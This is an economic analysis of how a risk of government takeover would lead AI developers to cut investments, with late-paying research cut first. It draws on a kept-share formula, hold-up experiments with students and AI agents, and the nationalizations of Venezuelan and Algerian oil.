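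The argument has some weak points. US courts have limited the president's emergency powers by ruling against President Trump's tariffs, though Redwood Research replies that those were taxes, whereas banning a transaction is an outright restriction. The administration has also relaxed some controls on chip exports, but Redwood Research answers that American companies profit from those sales, while almost nobody at home would benefit if a leading developer left. Redwood Research is less sure where each developer's computing is, because it found no good estimates, although the big cloud companies have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The whole argument is also a forecast about how a president would react.

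Individuals remain free to leave the country with their own money, but Redwood Research doubts that they would remember enough to compete with American developers. This is compatible with jhallard's view that the knowledge is in people's heads if researchers need the code and chips as much as the company needs the researchers. A researcher who quits can find code and chips at another American developer, but would have a harder time finding them abroad. If the state took over all the leading developers at once, the researchers would have few good places to go.

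Redwood Research considers it much easier to stop a company from leaving the country than to nationalize it. It argues that the president cannot seize private property without Congress's consent, and that the Defense Production Act provisions that once allowed seizure have expired. Developers would therefore probably lose the ability to leave some time before they lost control of their companies. A developer that wanted assets beyond the state's reach would have to build them abroad well in advance, and would still need chips from manufacturers that Washington can pressure.

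## Which investments the theory says would be cut first

An AI developer that expects a takeover has most reason to cut spending on the assets whose returns it is least likely to keep. Its assets differ in how soon they earn a return, how fast they lose value and how much the developer could save from a takeover, so it expects to keep a different share of the return on each. The basic model used a single kept share, s, for the whole firm, but the same reasoning applies to each asset separately.

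### A kept share for each asset

Suppose an asset starts earning one dollar a year as soon as the developer pays for it, and its earnings shrink at a rate δ a year, so that after t years it earns e^(−δt) dollars a year. If the developer discounts future money at a rate r and there is no risk of a takeover, the asset is worth 1/(r + δ) dollars.

Now add a takeover hazard h that is the same every year. The chance that the state has not acted after t years is e^(−ht), so the developer expects to collect only 1/(r + δ + h) before a takeover. As a fraction of the asset's full value, this is

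(r + δ)/(r + δ + h) = 1 − h/(r + δ + h).

The remaining fraction, h/(r + δ + h), is the value still to come when the state acts. The owner may save some of it through compensation, by selling the asset or by leaving with it. If m is the fraction saved, the kept share is

s = 1 − [h/(r + δ + h)](1 − m).

Assets that last for decades are much more exposed than assets that decay quickly (those with a large δ), which have little value left for the state to take.

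Some spending earns nothing for the first D years, and a takeover may come during the wait. This delay multiplies the share collected before a takeover by e^(−hD). If a is this smaller share, the kept share is a + m(1 − a).

Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002), in *Hazards of Expropriation*, derived the version with m = 0 for Chinese farmers, whose village leaders sometimes reassigned their plots to other households. In their model, a farmer improves the soil until the last unit of improvement returns r + δ + h times its cost each year, instead of r + δ. They tested this with a 1995 survey of 727 households in 31 villages. Organic fertilizer improves the soil for four or five years, while chemical fertilizer helps for one season. Farmers who were more likely to lose their plots used less organic fertilizer, as if the risk were "a tax on investment", but their use of chemical fertilizer did not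 change detectably.

Jacoby and colleagues also estimated that guaranteeing farmers their plots for 15 or 30 years would raise the plots' value by less than 1%, because organic fertilizer adds little to the harvest. Leight (2013), in *Reallocating wealth?*, found much larger effects in rural China, where a higher chance of losing a plot lowered both inputs and output by around one standard deviation. Both studies found that insecure farmers invest less, but their estimates of the resulting loss differ.

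### Four assets compared

The table applies the formula to four kinds of spending by an AI developer. It uses a discount rate of 0.10 and a hazard of 0.15, close to the average of 0.16 that Jacoby and colleagues estimated for Chinese plots. A hazard of 0.15 means a 14% chance of a takeover in any year and a just over 50% chance within five years. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to show the differences between assets.

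| Asset | Decay rate δ | Wait before it pays (years) | Fraction saved m | Kept share s | Kept share if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Buildings and power | 0.04 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| A trained model | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Research that pays after three years | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Late-paying research has by far the lowest kept share (s). With the square-root returns of the basic model, the developer spends s² times what it would spend without the threat, so it would cut this research by 64% and the other three items by 12% to 20%. The research still has the lowest kept share when the hazard is low. At h = 0.03, its share is 0.88, while the others are all above 0.96.

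Owners would keep almost the same share of the value of buildings and trained models, but for different reasons. A model loses most of its value within a year or two, so its owner has little left to lose in a takeover. A building would still have most of its value when the state takes over, and its owner would keep that value only if the state paid for the building or let the owner sell it.

Compensation therefore determines what the developer would cut after research, and it can also change what would be cut first. If the state paid nothing for buildings but researchers could still leave with 30% of the value of their work, the kept share on buildings would be 0.48, and the developer would cut them first. If the researchers could take nothing either, the kept share would be lowest for research, at 0.43 against 0.48 for buildings, though research that paid off within about two years would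 do better than buildings. The 30% goes mainly to the researchers who leave, so for outside shareholders the kept share on research is closer to 0.43 whatever happens to buildings.

A state that promises to pay market value may still pay too little for long-lived assets, because fear of a takeover lowers their market value. *Should Expropriation Risk Be Part of the Discount Rate?*, an article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, examines how tribunals treat this risk when they set damages. Suppose a court values a building at what a buyer would pay if they expected the state to seize it without payment. The court would add h to the discount rate and value the building at only 48% of its worth without the threat. The building's kept share would fall to 0.73. The kept share for chips valued in the same way would be higher, at 0.91, because less of their value lies in the distant future.

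### How good the inputs are

The decay rate for chips is publicly disputed. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over six years in its accounts, while Fortune (2026) reports an analysis that puts the real economic life of AI hardware at about three years. According to Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), the investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of 0.3 a year, based on how often the processors in a supercomputer broke down between 2012 and 2019. That rate does not measure how fast newer chips make old ones uncompetitive.

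Rents in 2026 suggest that chips lose value more slowly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which put the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip by then about two generations old, 35% higher in October than in January. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent. But the firm invests in technology companies, and rents during a year of scarcity are weak evidence of rents in a normal year.

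Whether chips last three years or six matters greatly to people who invest in them but hardly affects the ranking. A six-year life gives a decay rate of about 0.17 and a kept share of 0.93, while a three-year life gives 0.33 and 0.95. The fraction of the chips' remaining value that the owner saves matters more, and 0.8 may be too high. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that the secondary market is thin because a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff. The companies that have these are largely the same ones that would be selling. If the owner saved only half of the remaining value, the kept share would be 0.85, and chips would be more exposed than buildings.

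The building's rate of 0.04 corresponds to a life of 25 years. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft extended the life it assumes for data centres and offices from 15 years to 25 in mid-2026. A 15-year life would change the building's kept share of 0.90 by less than 0.01. thezvi reports that Anthropic's junior debt was trading at a yield of around 8.5%, and using a discount rate of 0.085 instead of 0.10 changes no figure in the table's column for s by more than 0.01. If nobody saved anything, the shorter life would raise the share for buildings from 0.48 to 0.53 and the lower discount rate would reduce it to 0.45, but research would still have the lowest share. If lenders already charge for the risk of a takeover, part of the 8.5% reflects the hazard, and the formula should not count it twice.

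A decay rate of 1.0 looks too low for the trained model. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, studied OpenAI's GPT-5, which was the flagship for only four months in 2025. Competition shortened its run, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. An average life of four months implies a decay rate of 3 and a kept share of 0.96, which would make a trained model the safest item in the table.

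But the same study's estimates suggest that training a new model is more exposed than the table indicates, because the model itself provides only part of the return. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned about $2 billion in gross profit while GPT-5 was its flagship, after spending about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before its release. They suggest that some of the research will help later models. For the $5 billion to break even, the other $3 billion must come from that later benefit, which is much like late-paying research. If the kept share is 0.96 for 40% of the return and 0.60 for the other 60%, the average is about 0.74.

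The figures for research are guesses, but the result holds even if they change a lot. If the wait were one year instead of three, research would keep 0.70, and if it were five years, 0.52. Companies may already spend too little on such work, and a takeover threat would add to that bias. *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams) found that private spending on cancer research is skewed away from projects that take a long time to finish. It suggests two causes, short-sighted firms and fixed-term patents.

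The hazard of a takeover would probably rise as AI systems approached a capability threshold. Suppose it is 0.05 for two years and 0.30 after that. The share of value the firm expects to keep then rises from 0.90 to 0.95 for the trained model, because most of its earnings arrive before the hazard increases, but falls from 0.60 to 0.53 for the research. Jacoby and colleagues found a rising hazard on Chinese farm plots, and their model implies that a farmer facing one does not fully replace what the soil loses each year.

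With these adjustments, and if the state pays reasonably well for physical assets, the theory predicts that firms will cut late-paying research first (0.60), then the training of new models (0.74), then chips (0.85), and finally buildings and power (0.90). If the state pays nothing, either research or buildings could be cut first. When owners expect fair payment for property, the gap between research and buildings is the most reliable part of this ranking. The gap between chips and buildings is too small to trust.

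### What the ranking leaves out

As in the basic model, the size of a cut also depends on how quickly returns diminish, and the 64% cut in research assumes square-root returns. If the value of trained models rose with the 0.9 power of spending, each extra dollar would be worth almost as much as the one before, and a kept share of 0.90 would cut spending on them by about as much. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that a model's measured performance improves by less and less as spending grows, while its commercial value may rise faster than its cost. If they are right, even a small threat could cause a large cut in training, and the size of the cuts would not follow the order of the kept shares.

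A developer that invests less in one asset will also invest less in the assets that depend on it. If it orders fewer chips, it has less use for a building to hold them, so it will cut its building plans by more than the share of the building's value it expects to keep would imply. The same applies to chips and data. Zhang and Zhang assume that a 10% change in their relative cost would change their proportions by only about 8%, so a developer could not make up for missing chips with more data.

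A chip's exposure also depends on the work it does. Anthropic uses most of its computing for training and research and runs all of it as one pool, according to Tom's Hardware. A chip running an experiment that will pay off in 2029 has the same kept share as late research, but the developer can move it to a paying customer the next day. While customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply, it could cut research first and keep buying chips. Capital spending would not fall, and outside observers would probably miss the drop in research's share of computing because companies rarely publish that figure.

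A slowdown by rivals can reverse the effect for models. In Zhang and Zhang's theory, a model is worth more the further it is ahead, so every improvement by one developer lowers the value of what the others already have. If all developers faced the same threat and slowed their research, so that the decay rate of a trained model fell from 1.0 to 0.7, a model with the same initial earnings would be worth about a third more to its owner, even after allowing for the takeover. Spending on models that pay quickly might therefore rise while longer research shrank. This would not happen if only one developer faced the threat, or if foreign rivals kept going. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A developer that believes this can't treat such research as optional, even if the returns come late.

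Contracts limit what a developer can cut and when. Rented chips that it can return on 90 days' notice put little money at risk, so in theory it has almost no reason to cut them before a takeover, but they are the easiest thing to cut if fear of one rises suddenly. Anthropic can't cancel most of its other large computing contracts, and Tom's Hardware puts the lead time for buying capacity at 12 to 18 months. The first visible cuts after a new threat would therefore be to flexible contracts, hiring and projects not yet begun, and the effect on large orders would show only a year or more later. Anyone comparing the theory with a developer's accounts has to consider which cuts the developer was able to make.

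### Spending that may rise

Some spending raises the share a developer keeps of its other investments. Suppose a developer owns all four assets in the table, each worth $100 billion if no takeover were possible. It expects to keep about $334 billion of the $400 billion. If lobbying, legal work or closer cooperation with officials lowered the hazard from 0.15 to 0.12, it would expect to keep about $343 billion, so it should be willing to spend up to $9 billion on such efforts. Most of this gain comes at the state's expense, so the firm and the state together gain much less. The incentive grows with the amount already invested, so a developer that had cut its research would still have reason to lobby to protect the assets it had built.

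Jacoby and colleagues expected something similar in China, where farmers might lobby to keep their most fertile plots. They could not measure it because their survey did not record households' ties to village leaders.

Raising the fraction saved, m, works in the same way. On research worth $100 billion, raising m from 0.3 to 0.5 is worth $11.5 billion to whoever holds the claim. A developer could do this by placing some work abroad, or by leaving its methods unwritten so that they leave with its staff. Both make the research less productive. Eaton and Gersovitz describe an investor who faces the same trade-off and picks a worse technology because a government could make less use of it. Some of these measures may be worthwhile even for a developer that never expects to leave, since a better outside option improves its terms in every negotiation with the state.

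An owner who may lose an asset also has a reason to use it up sooner. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 2000) found that insecure ownership has a large effect on how countries use their forests and petroleum. Cutting trees takes little capital, but pumping oil takes expensive wells that an insecure owner may not want to drill. An AI developer is closer to a forest owner, because its chips are already running and its models already exist. It could release models earlier, charge less to win customers quickly and spend more on selling, all of which would bring in revenue sooner.

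It is less clear whether safety research would be cut early, because much of its benefit comes late but some of it might make a takeover less likely, and people disagree about which effect is stronger.

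## Laboratory experiments on hold-up

The ranking of cuts and the models behind it assume that investors anticipate hold-up and that both sides care only about money. Economists test these assumptions by having volunteers, usually students, play out a hold-up for small sums. In the standard experiment, one player can pay to create something valuable. The other player then proposes how to divide the value, and the investor either accepts or gets nothing. If both players cared only about money, the second would offer almost nothing, and the investor, expecting this, would never invest.

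### Investing when theory says not to

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson ran a hold-up experiment with business and economics students in Stockholm. The investor could spend 60 Swedish kronor, about $8 at the time, to create 100 kronor, and each pair played once. In theory, no one should invest, but 14 of the 40 investors who could not exchange messages with their partners did (35%). The other 26 pairs each missed out on a gain of 40 kronor. The most common offer gave the investor 80 kronor, which refunded the 60 and split the remaining 40 equally. But the average offer was only 49, and those who invested lost about 13 kronor on average.

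Some of this extra investment may have causes other than trust in other people's fairness. Ellingsen and Johannesson suspect that some students invested by mistake or because playing was more fun than sitting out. When theory predicts no investment, every mistake counts as investing too much. The result also depends on the experiment's design. The Economics Network, a site for economics lecturers, describes a classroom version of hold-up in which the prediction that assumes selfish players works well.

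The offers of 80 matter for the basic model, which assumes an even split that ignores the cost of the investment. Refunding that cost and splitting only the remainder has the same effect as the state paying half the cost, so this kind of fairness would eliminate the underinvestment. Hackett (1994), in *Incomplete Contracting*, tested the prediction that past investment does not affect how people divide a surplus, and strongly rejected it.

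Demands for fairness can also hurt an investor. *Hold-up induced by demand for fairness* describes a game in which selfish players would have no hold-up problem, but people who insist on an equal division could create one. Participants invested less than half of the time. A public that considered AI profits unfairly large could create the same problem for a developer, even where a purely profit-minded partner would not.

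### Promises, threats and revenge

In two further versions of the Stockholm experiment, one player could send a written message. When the partner could write before the investment decision, 16 of 30 investors went ahead (53%). When the investor could write, 21 of 33 did (64%). Only the second increase over the original 35% was statistically significant.

The partners' promises were more reliable than the investors' threats. Ten investments followed an explicit promise of 70 or 80 kronor, and the partners kept all ten promises. Nine investors threatened to reject any offer below a certain amount. Five of their partners offered less anyway, and only one of those five investors carried out the threat. On average, investors made a profit of about 9 kronor in the version with promises and lost about 6 kronor in the version with threats. Ellingsen and Johannesson attribute the difference to a dislike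 of unequal outcomes, which makes a fair promise easier to keep. It also makes a threat harder to carry out, because rejecting the offer leaves the investor 60 kronor down and the partner with no loss. They concede that the investors may instead have been good at spotting insincere promises, though they doubt it.

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, used a different form of bargaining, in which each side names the share it wants. Without messages, investment was low and the two sides' claims were often incompatible. Messages helped but did not fully solve these problems, and investors again did at least as well when their partner wrote the messages as when they wrote them themselves.

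In these experiments, the person who made the promise also decided whether to keep it. In a government these are often different people, and an official who cancels a predecessor's promise may not feel like a liar. The laboratory results are therefore better evidence about promises that a president will still be in office to keep than about promises that must last ten years.

In *Hold-Up* (2013), Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen studied revenge by having 60 students at the University of Arizona play five rounds each of an investment game with changing partners. If the investor did not invest, both players got $2. If the investor did invest, the partner could share, which gave each of them $5, or grab, which left the investor with $1 and the partner with $9. After a grab, the investor could give up that $1 in revenge.

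The two versions of the game differed only in how revenge affected the partner's payoff. In one, revenge cut it from $9 to $2, as when a painter destroys a portrait that the buyer refuses to pay for. In the other, revenge left the partner with $10, as when a student has already learned what the tutor taught. Selfish players would not invest in either version.

| | Investor can destroy the proceeds | Partner keeps the proceeds |
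|---|---|---|
| Investor went in | 57 of 75 plays | 30 of 75 plays |
| Partner then grabbed | 37 of 57 | 27 of 30 |
| Investor took revenge | 14 of 37 | 0 of 27 |
| Investor's average payoff from going in | $2.16 | $1.40 |

Fear of revenge helped only when the investor still controlled what the investment had produced. Even then, most partners grabbed, and they earned an average of $6.35 by doing so, compared with $5 for sharing. Investors earned barely more than the $2 they could have had by staying out.

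If the state had seized a developer's data centres and model weights, the developer would be in the second version, with nothing left to destroy. Under an equity stake or a licence, it would be closer to the first version, since its staff could still work less or leave. But this restraint, too, would weaken if AI replaced the researchers.

### Written contracts and shared ownership

A state can usually change a contract it has signed, so it matters whether a contract helps when one side is free to ignore it. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) studied this with 960 participants in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* A seller could spend 8 euros to adapt an item for one buyer, which raised its value to the buyer from 10 euros to 22. In the first group there was no contract, and the buyer named a price after the seller had decided whether to invest. The second group had a fixed price of 15 euros.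 In the third, the buyer had an option to purchase at 15 euros but could not offer another price. In the fourth, the buyer had the same option but could let it lapse and offer a new price.

In theory, only the strict option gets the seller to adapt the item. The buyer would pay 15 for an adapted item but not for an unadapted one, so the seller has to adapt it to make a sale. Under the fixed price, the seller gets 15 either way and has no reason to spend 8 on adapting it. If the option can lapse, the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the money and then offer almost nothing.

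Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, gave the same four contracts to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and told each to maximize its own side's profit. They used the same numbers in thousands of dollars, or three times those amounts. The table shows how often the seller invested.

| Contract | Theory | People | AI agents |
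|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | 0% | 23.4% | 0% |
| Strict option | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option that can lapse | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

Among human participants, the option that could lapse raised investment by about 26 percentage points, although it was not binding. Yao and colleagues report that Hoppe and Schmitz explain this by saying that each side used the contract as a reference point for what it was entitled to. The fixed price did worse than no contract. A state's written promise to a developer might therefore have some value even if no court would enforce it, provided it set a price and gave the developer a reason to invest.

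But this extra protection came from the human bargainers, and it disappeared when AI agents replaced them. Yao and colleagues asked the buyer agents separately what they would pay for an adapted unit worth $22,000, and none offered more than $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximize profit did not change how often the sellers invested under either option or without a contract. To check whether the models had recognized a textbook problem and repeated its answer, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the strict option even without an adaptation. No seller then adapted, which suggests that the agents were following the payoffs. A finance ministry or a developer's board that considered only its payoffs would also behave as the theory predicts.

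In Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, joint ownership is rarely best, because each owner can block the other. *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights* (Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt, 2005) tested this with 188 students in Munich. Two players each invested between 1 and 10 units, one after the other. Each unit cost the investor 12 and added 22 to the value of a shared project. Joint owners each received half of that value, so a unit brought its investor only 11, and theory predicts that both would invest the minimum. With a single owner, it predicts that the owner would invest 10 and the other player, who received a fixed wage, would invest 1.

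When one student began as the sole owner and could give the other a half share, 81% did so. Joint owners then invested 15.4 units between them, compared with 11.3 under a sole owner. The first student invested 8.9 units on average because the second tended to add about 0.8 units for each extra unit from the first. Ownership therefore affected investment, as the theory predicts, but joint ownership led to more investment even though the theory ranked it lower. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to a mix of fair and selfish people, and argue that ownership wouldn't matter if everyone were fair.

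Joint ownership worked because the second owner also invested, so this result seems to favour a deal in which the state takes half of an AI developer only if the state contributes too. The second player put in the minimum in almost a third of the joint-ownership cases. If the second player had always done so, the first would have received 11 for every 12 spent and had no reason to invest. A state that took half the returns and contributed nothing would be like a second player who always put in the minimum, but one that supplied electricity, chips or protection from theft might be a better partner.

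### A ruler who can take everything

A few experiments give one player the power of a government. In *Commitment Versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters, 1995), a peasant invests and a dictator taxes the proceeds. The players together earned significantly more when the dictator had to commit to a tax rate before the peasant invested.

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, studied promises that bind only some of the time. The 160 participants, students in Argentina, played citizens and rulers under neutral labels. A citizen chose an effort e between 0 and 1, which produced 0.5 + 2e and reduced the citizen's leisure by e²/2. The ruler promised a tax beforehand, but it was binding only with probability π. Otherwise the ruler could set a new tax and take everything.

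A selfish citizen expects to keep only a fraction π of each extra unit produced, so π corresponds to the kept share in the basic model. The citizen works until the expected marginal return on effort, 2π, equals its marginal cost, e. Effort should be 0 if promises never bind, 0.5 if they bind a quarter of the time, and the maximum if they bind three quarters of the time. The two players' combined payoff should be 1, 1.875 and 2.5, respectively.

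The combined payoff rose when promises were more binding, but people cooperated more than predicted when promises were weak and less than predicted when they were strong. Small improvements in commitment had no significant effect, although the theory predicts that going from no binding promises to a 25% chance that promises bind would nearly double the payoff. In a fourth version, the citizen could make a binding offer to pay the ruler for giving up power, which also improved the outcome.

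Galiani and colleagues note the same pattern in the peasant-dictator experiment, where people invested too much without commitment and too little with it. Mistakes could explain part of this pattern, since at the extremes they can only push results towards the middle. Even so, the earlier calculations probably exaggerate both how much investment falls when a state can take the returns and how much it recovers when the state makes a partly credible promise.

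In an experiment by Bracht and Feltovich, the player who divided the proceeds could first put money in escrow, and would lose it by keeping all the proceeds. Only a large deposit led to investment and sharing. This agrees with the calculation that a state's deposit would have to exceed what it could gain by breaking its promise.

In *The Dictatorial Public Goods Game*, Camera, Charness and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a seizure. They put 180 students at Chapman University in California into groups of four. In each of 15 rounds, every member received 10 tokens and could put some into a common pool. In two of the three versions, a randomly chosen member then decided whether to double the pool and share it equally or to keep it.

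The threat of seizure had no statistically significant effect on contributions, which averaged 4.3 tokens when nobody could take the pool and 4.3 and 3.6 in the two versions where somebody could. An actual seizure had a much larger effect. In one version, contributions averaged 2.9 tokens after a round in which the chosen member took the pool and 4.7 after a round in which that member shared it. In the other, they averaged 2.5 and 4.6.

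If investors in AI behaved the same way, years of talk about nationalization would reduce spending only slightly, and the first takeover would reduce it sharply at every other developer. But the game is an imperfect model of hold-up, because any contributor might turn out to be the one who could take the pool, and selfish players would contribute nothing even without that risk. Developers also have lawyers and lenders whose job is to anticipate losses that a student in a 45-minute session might not think about.

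Camera and colleagues also found that the chosen member was more likely to share when the pool was larger, by about four percentage points for each extra token that the other members contributed on average. In Thomas and Worrall's model, more investment makes seizure more tempting, but here the other members' generosity apparently made the chosen member more generous.

### From students to states

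Governments may show less restraint than the students in these experiments. A student who keeps the whole pool takes money from three other students for personal use, but an official who takes over an AI developer can believe that the money is going to the public, so a sense of fairness might favour the takeover. The experiments also involved only a few dollars, and someone who gives up that much to be fair might not give up billions that belong to taxpayers.

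Participants in these experiments chose whether or how much to invest, but never chose between assets that pay off at different times. There is therefore no laboratory evidence for or against the prediction that a developer would cut research that pays off late before cutting chips or buildings. Economists could test it by offering participants one investment that pays in the next round and a more valuable one that pays five rounds later, with a known chance in each round that another player takes whatever remains.

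## What firms in other industries cut before a takeover

Foreign oil companies in Venezuela had to choose between investments that pay off soon and investments that pay off late, a choice no laboratory experiment has yet offered. They held concessions, rights to produce oil in an area for a fixed term. Many were due to end in the early 1980s, when the fields would pass to the state, but the state took over the whole industry at the end of 1975. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, follows the industry through about fifty years of government yearbooks and other records. The CIA's *Venezuela* (1972), then a confidential memorandum, describes how the companies behaved four years before the takeover.

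### The order of the cuts in Venezuela

From 1943 to 1958 the government and the companies split profits about equally under stable rules, and the industry grew. In 1958, after a dictatorship fell, the new government raised its share to 65% by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions. Under the Reversion Law of July 1971, the state would also receive pipelines, refineries and office buildings outside the concession areas when the concessions ended. In March 1974 the president appointed a commission to advise on taking control before then, as he explained in a speech, *Palabras pronunciadas por el señor Presidente de la República*. The table shows when each kind of activity began to fall.

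| Activity | Change | Years before the takeover that the fall began |
|---|---|---|
| All wells completed | Sharp drop in 1957, then low until 1975 | 18 |
| Foreign staff | Falling from 1957, down 84% between 1961 and 1975 | 18 |
| Capital spending | Down more than 70% between 1958 and 1961 | 17 |
| Wells in search of new fields | 73 in 1959, 1 in 1970 | About 16 |
| Oil output | Rising until 1970, then falling | 5 |

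The oil companies' investment fell more than a decade before their output did. They almost stopped looking for new fields, but they still drilled most of their wells to get more oil from known fields, and the number of these wells did not reach its low until 1975. This is the predicted order, because a new field may take years to produce any sales, while a well in a known field can pay off quickly. According to the CIA, the companies finished the projects they had under way before cutting investment sharply.

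Çakır Melek uses an example to explain why output kept rising. A company with 100 barrels in the ground and no fear of losing them might pump 10 a year for ten years. If it expects to lose its rights after two years, it pumps more than 10 in each of those years. From the early 1960s to the mid-1970s, the companies in Venezuela pumped more oil each year than they added to reserves.

The evidence on upkeep is less direct. In every year from 1962 to 1967, the oil companies' depreciation exceeded their new spending, and the book value of American oil holdings fell from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion. The 1971 law then required companies to deposit 10% of their yearly depreciation allowances in a fund to repair or replace equipment that officials found in poor condition when the concessions ended. The companies estimated the cost at up to $45 million a year, about 11% of their 1970 earnings. Legislators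 apparently expected to inherit worn-out equipment, but their expectation is weaker evidence than a record of neglected repairs. Çakır Melek also raises the possibility that the companies closed some wells before the takeover and that these produced less when the state reopened them.

Drilling in Venezuela fell again as the takeover approached. The number of wells drilled fell by 53% between 1971 and 1975, even though rising oil prices were increasing drilling in the United States. Venezuela drilled 132 fewer wells in 1975 than in 1974, the sharpest fall in the region, according to *Petroleum developments in South America, Central America, and Caribbean area in 1975*.

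### What the companies went on buying

The companies kept spending where it protected their existing sales. American pollution rules were becoming stricter, so between 1968 and 1970 the companies built plants to remove sulphur from their fuel oil. This spending offset most of the depreciation on their older investments. Creole, the largest producer, had just finished a $120 million plant when it announced a $45 million expansion in 1971.

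Shell, Occidental and Mobil also signed service contracts in the months after the Reversion Law to develop oilfields in southern Lake Maracaibo, at a cost of about $200 million. The government had recently introduced these contracts in place of concessions. The CIA reports that the companies were counting on a "reasonable" application of the law, which the president had privately promised. In December 1971 he issued decrees that set minimum exports for each company and raised the government's share of profits to an estimated 90%. Most companies then cut their investment plans. The takeover in 1975 covered service contracts as well as concessions.

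Investors outside oil were less worried. American oil holdings in Venezuela shrank between 1961 and 1967, but the book value of other American investments there rose by almost 20%. Manufacturers had the government's encouragement and did not take the oil companies' troubles as a warning until the decrees of late 1971. A state that restrains itself to protect its reputation relies on investors in other industries noticing what it does, and in Venezuela they were slow to react.

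### Taxes, cheaper oil and ageing fields

How much of the fall came from fear of losing the fields is uncertain. The end date of the concessions allows a rough check. Suppose that the owner loses everything without payment after a known number of years, T, instead of facing the same hazard every year. The kept share is then

s = 1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − D)).

Suppose the discount rate r is 0.10 and the concessions end in 1983. Suppose also that a new field takes five years to start producing (D = 5) and then declines by 5% a year (δ = 0.05), while a well in a known field takes one year (D = 1) and declines by 15% a year (δ = 0.15). In 1970, with 13 years left, a company would expect to keep 70% of the return on the new field and 95% of the return on the well. With the square-root returns of the basic model, it would spend about half as much on finding new fields as it would with permanent rights,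 and about 10% less on wells in known fields.

The search for new fields fell by almost 99%. The formula gives a fall that large if companies in 1970 already expected to lose everything at the end of 1975. But the CIA reports that most companies stayed confident about their Venezuelan business until December 1971, and its analysts thought in early 1972 that the government would probably seek a compromise. So the end date must have been only part of the reason.

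Higher taxes also contributed to the decline. When the government raised its share in 1958, the companies' part of each dollar of profit fell from 50 cents to 35. If they had to pay for exploration entirely out of their own share, the basic model would predict a cut of about half. Çakır Melek estimates that they could deduct about 65% of exploration costs from their taxes, which reduces the predicted cut to about a third. Both predictions are smaller than the 70% fall in capital spending, though the 1950s had been a boom and some decline was probably coming anyway. Because a higher tax also takes part of the returns, this explanation supports the theory of hold-up, but it weakens the claim that companies were reacting to a seizure still 17 years away.

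The ban on new concessions affected exploration more directly, because a company can look for oil only where it has the right to drill. Çakır Melek treats the ban as the announcement that made companies expect a takeover. It probably did make them more doubtful about the future, but it would have reduced the number of new-field wells even if no company had expected a takeover.

Oil was also much cheaper to produce in the Persian Gulf, where the CIA estimated that a barrel cost 12 cents, compared with 51 cents for comparable crude in Venezuela. Venezuela's share of world oil exports fell from a third to about 14% during the 1960s. Companies with fields in both places had a good reason to invest in the Gulf, whatever they thought about Venezuelan politics. Low oil prices explain less of the collapse in Venezuelan capital spending, because spending in the rest of the world's oil industry was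 stable.

It is hard to tell whether the best fields had run out. In 1959, 25 of the 73 wells drilled in search of new fields found oil. In 1985, after a large state drilling programme, only 4 of 111 did. Çakır Melek concludes that finding new productive fields became harder after nationalization. Either lost expertise or a shortage of good fields could explain that. If good fields were scarce, the companies of the 1960s were right to think that little was left to find cheaply. But reserves grew after the takeover, and exploration spending rose more than sixteenfold between 1975 and 1982, compared with threefold in the United States and Canada. The state evidently thought exploration was worth the money, although it also had political reasons to expand.

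What the companies cut is therefore better evidence for the theory than how much they cut. Taxes and cheap foreign oil can explain why they invested less in Venezuela, but don't easily explain why they kept building sulphur plants while cutting exploration to a single well.

### When the foreign experts left

Foreigners made up 12% of Venezuela's oil workers in 1957 and about 2% at the takeover. They held the most important technical and managerial posts, and in 1970 more than 70% of them had a university degree. About 60% had left by 1968, three years before the Reversion Law. Some of these departures followed from the other cuts, because companies needed fewer geologists once they stopped looking for oil.

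Algeria, which nationalized its oil industry in stages from 1967, kept more detailed records of who left.

| Foreign staff in Algerian oil | 1962 | 1966 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and engineers | 562 | 413 | 381 |
| Technicians | 2,590 | 1,242 | 431 |
| Other workers | 1,482 | 286 | 0 |

The most skilled foreign staff stayed longest. In the four years before Algeria's first nationalization, the number of foreign managers and engineers fell by about a quarter, technicians by half and other workers by four fifths. Algeria became independent in 1962, so many of these people may have left for reasons that had nothing to do with oil. Local staff could also take over routine jobs sooner. In Venezuela, the share of white-collar staff among the remaining foreigners also rose, from 83% in 1957 to 95% at the takeover. These departures took years, whereas jhallard expects an AI developer's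 senior researchers to start leaving within a month of changes forced by the government.

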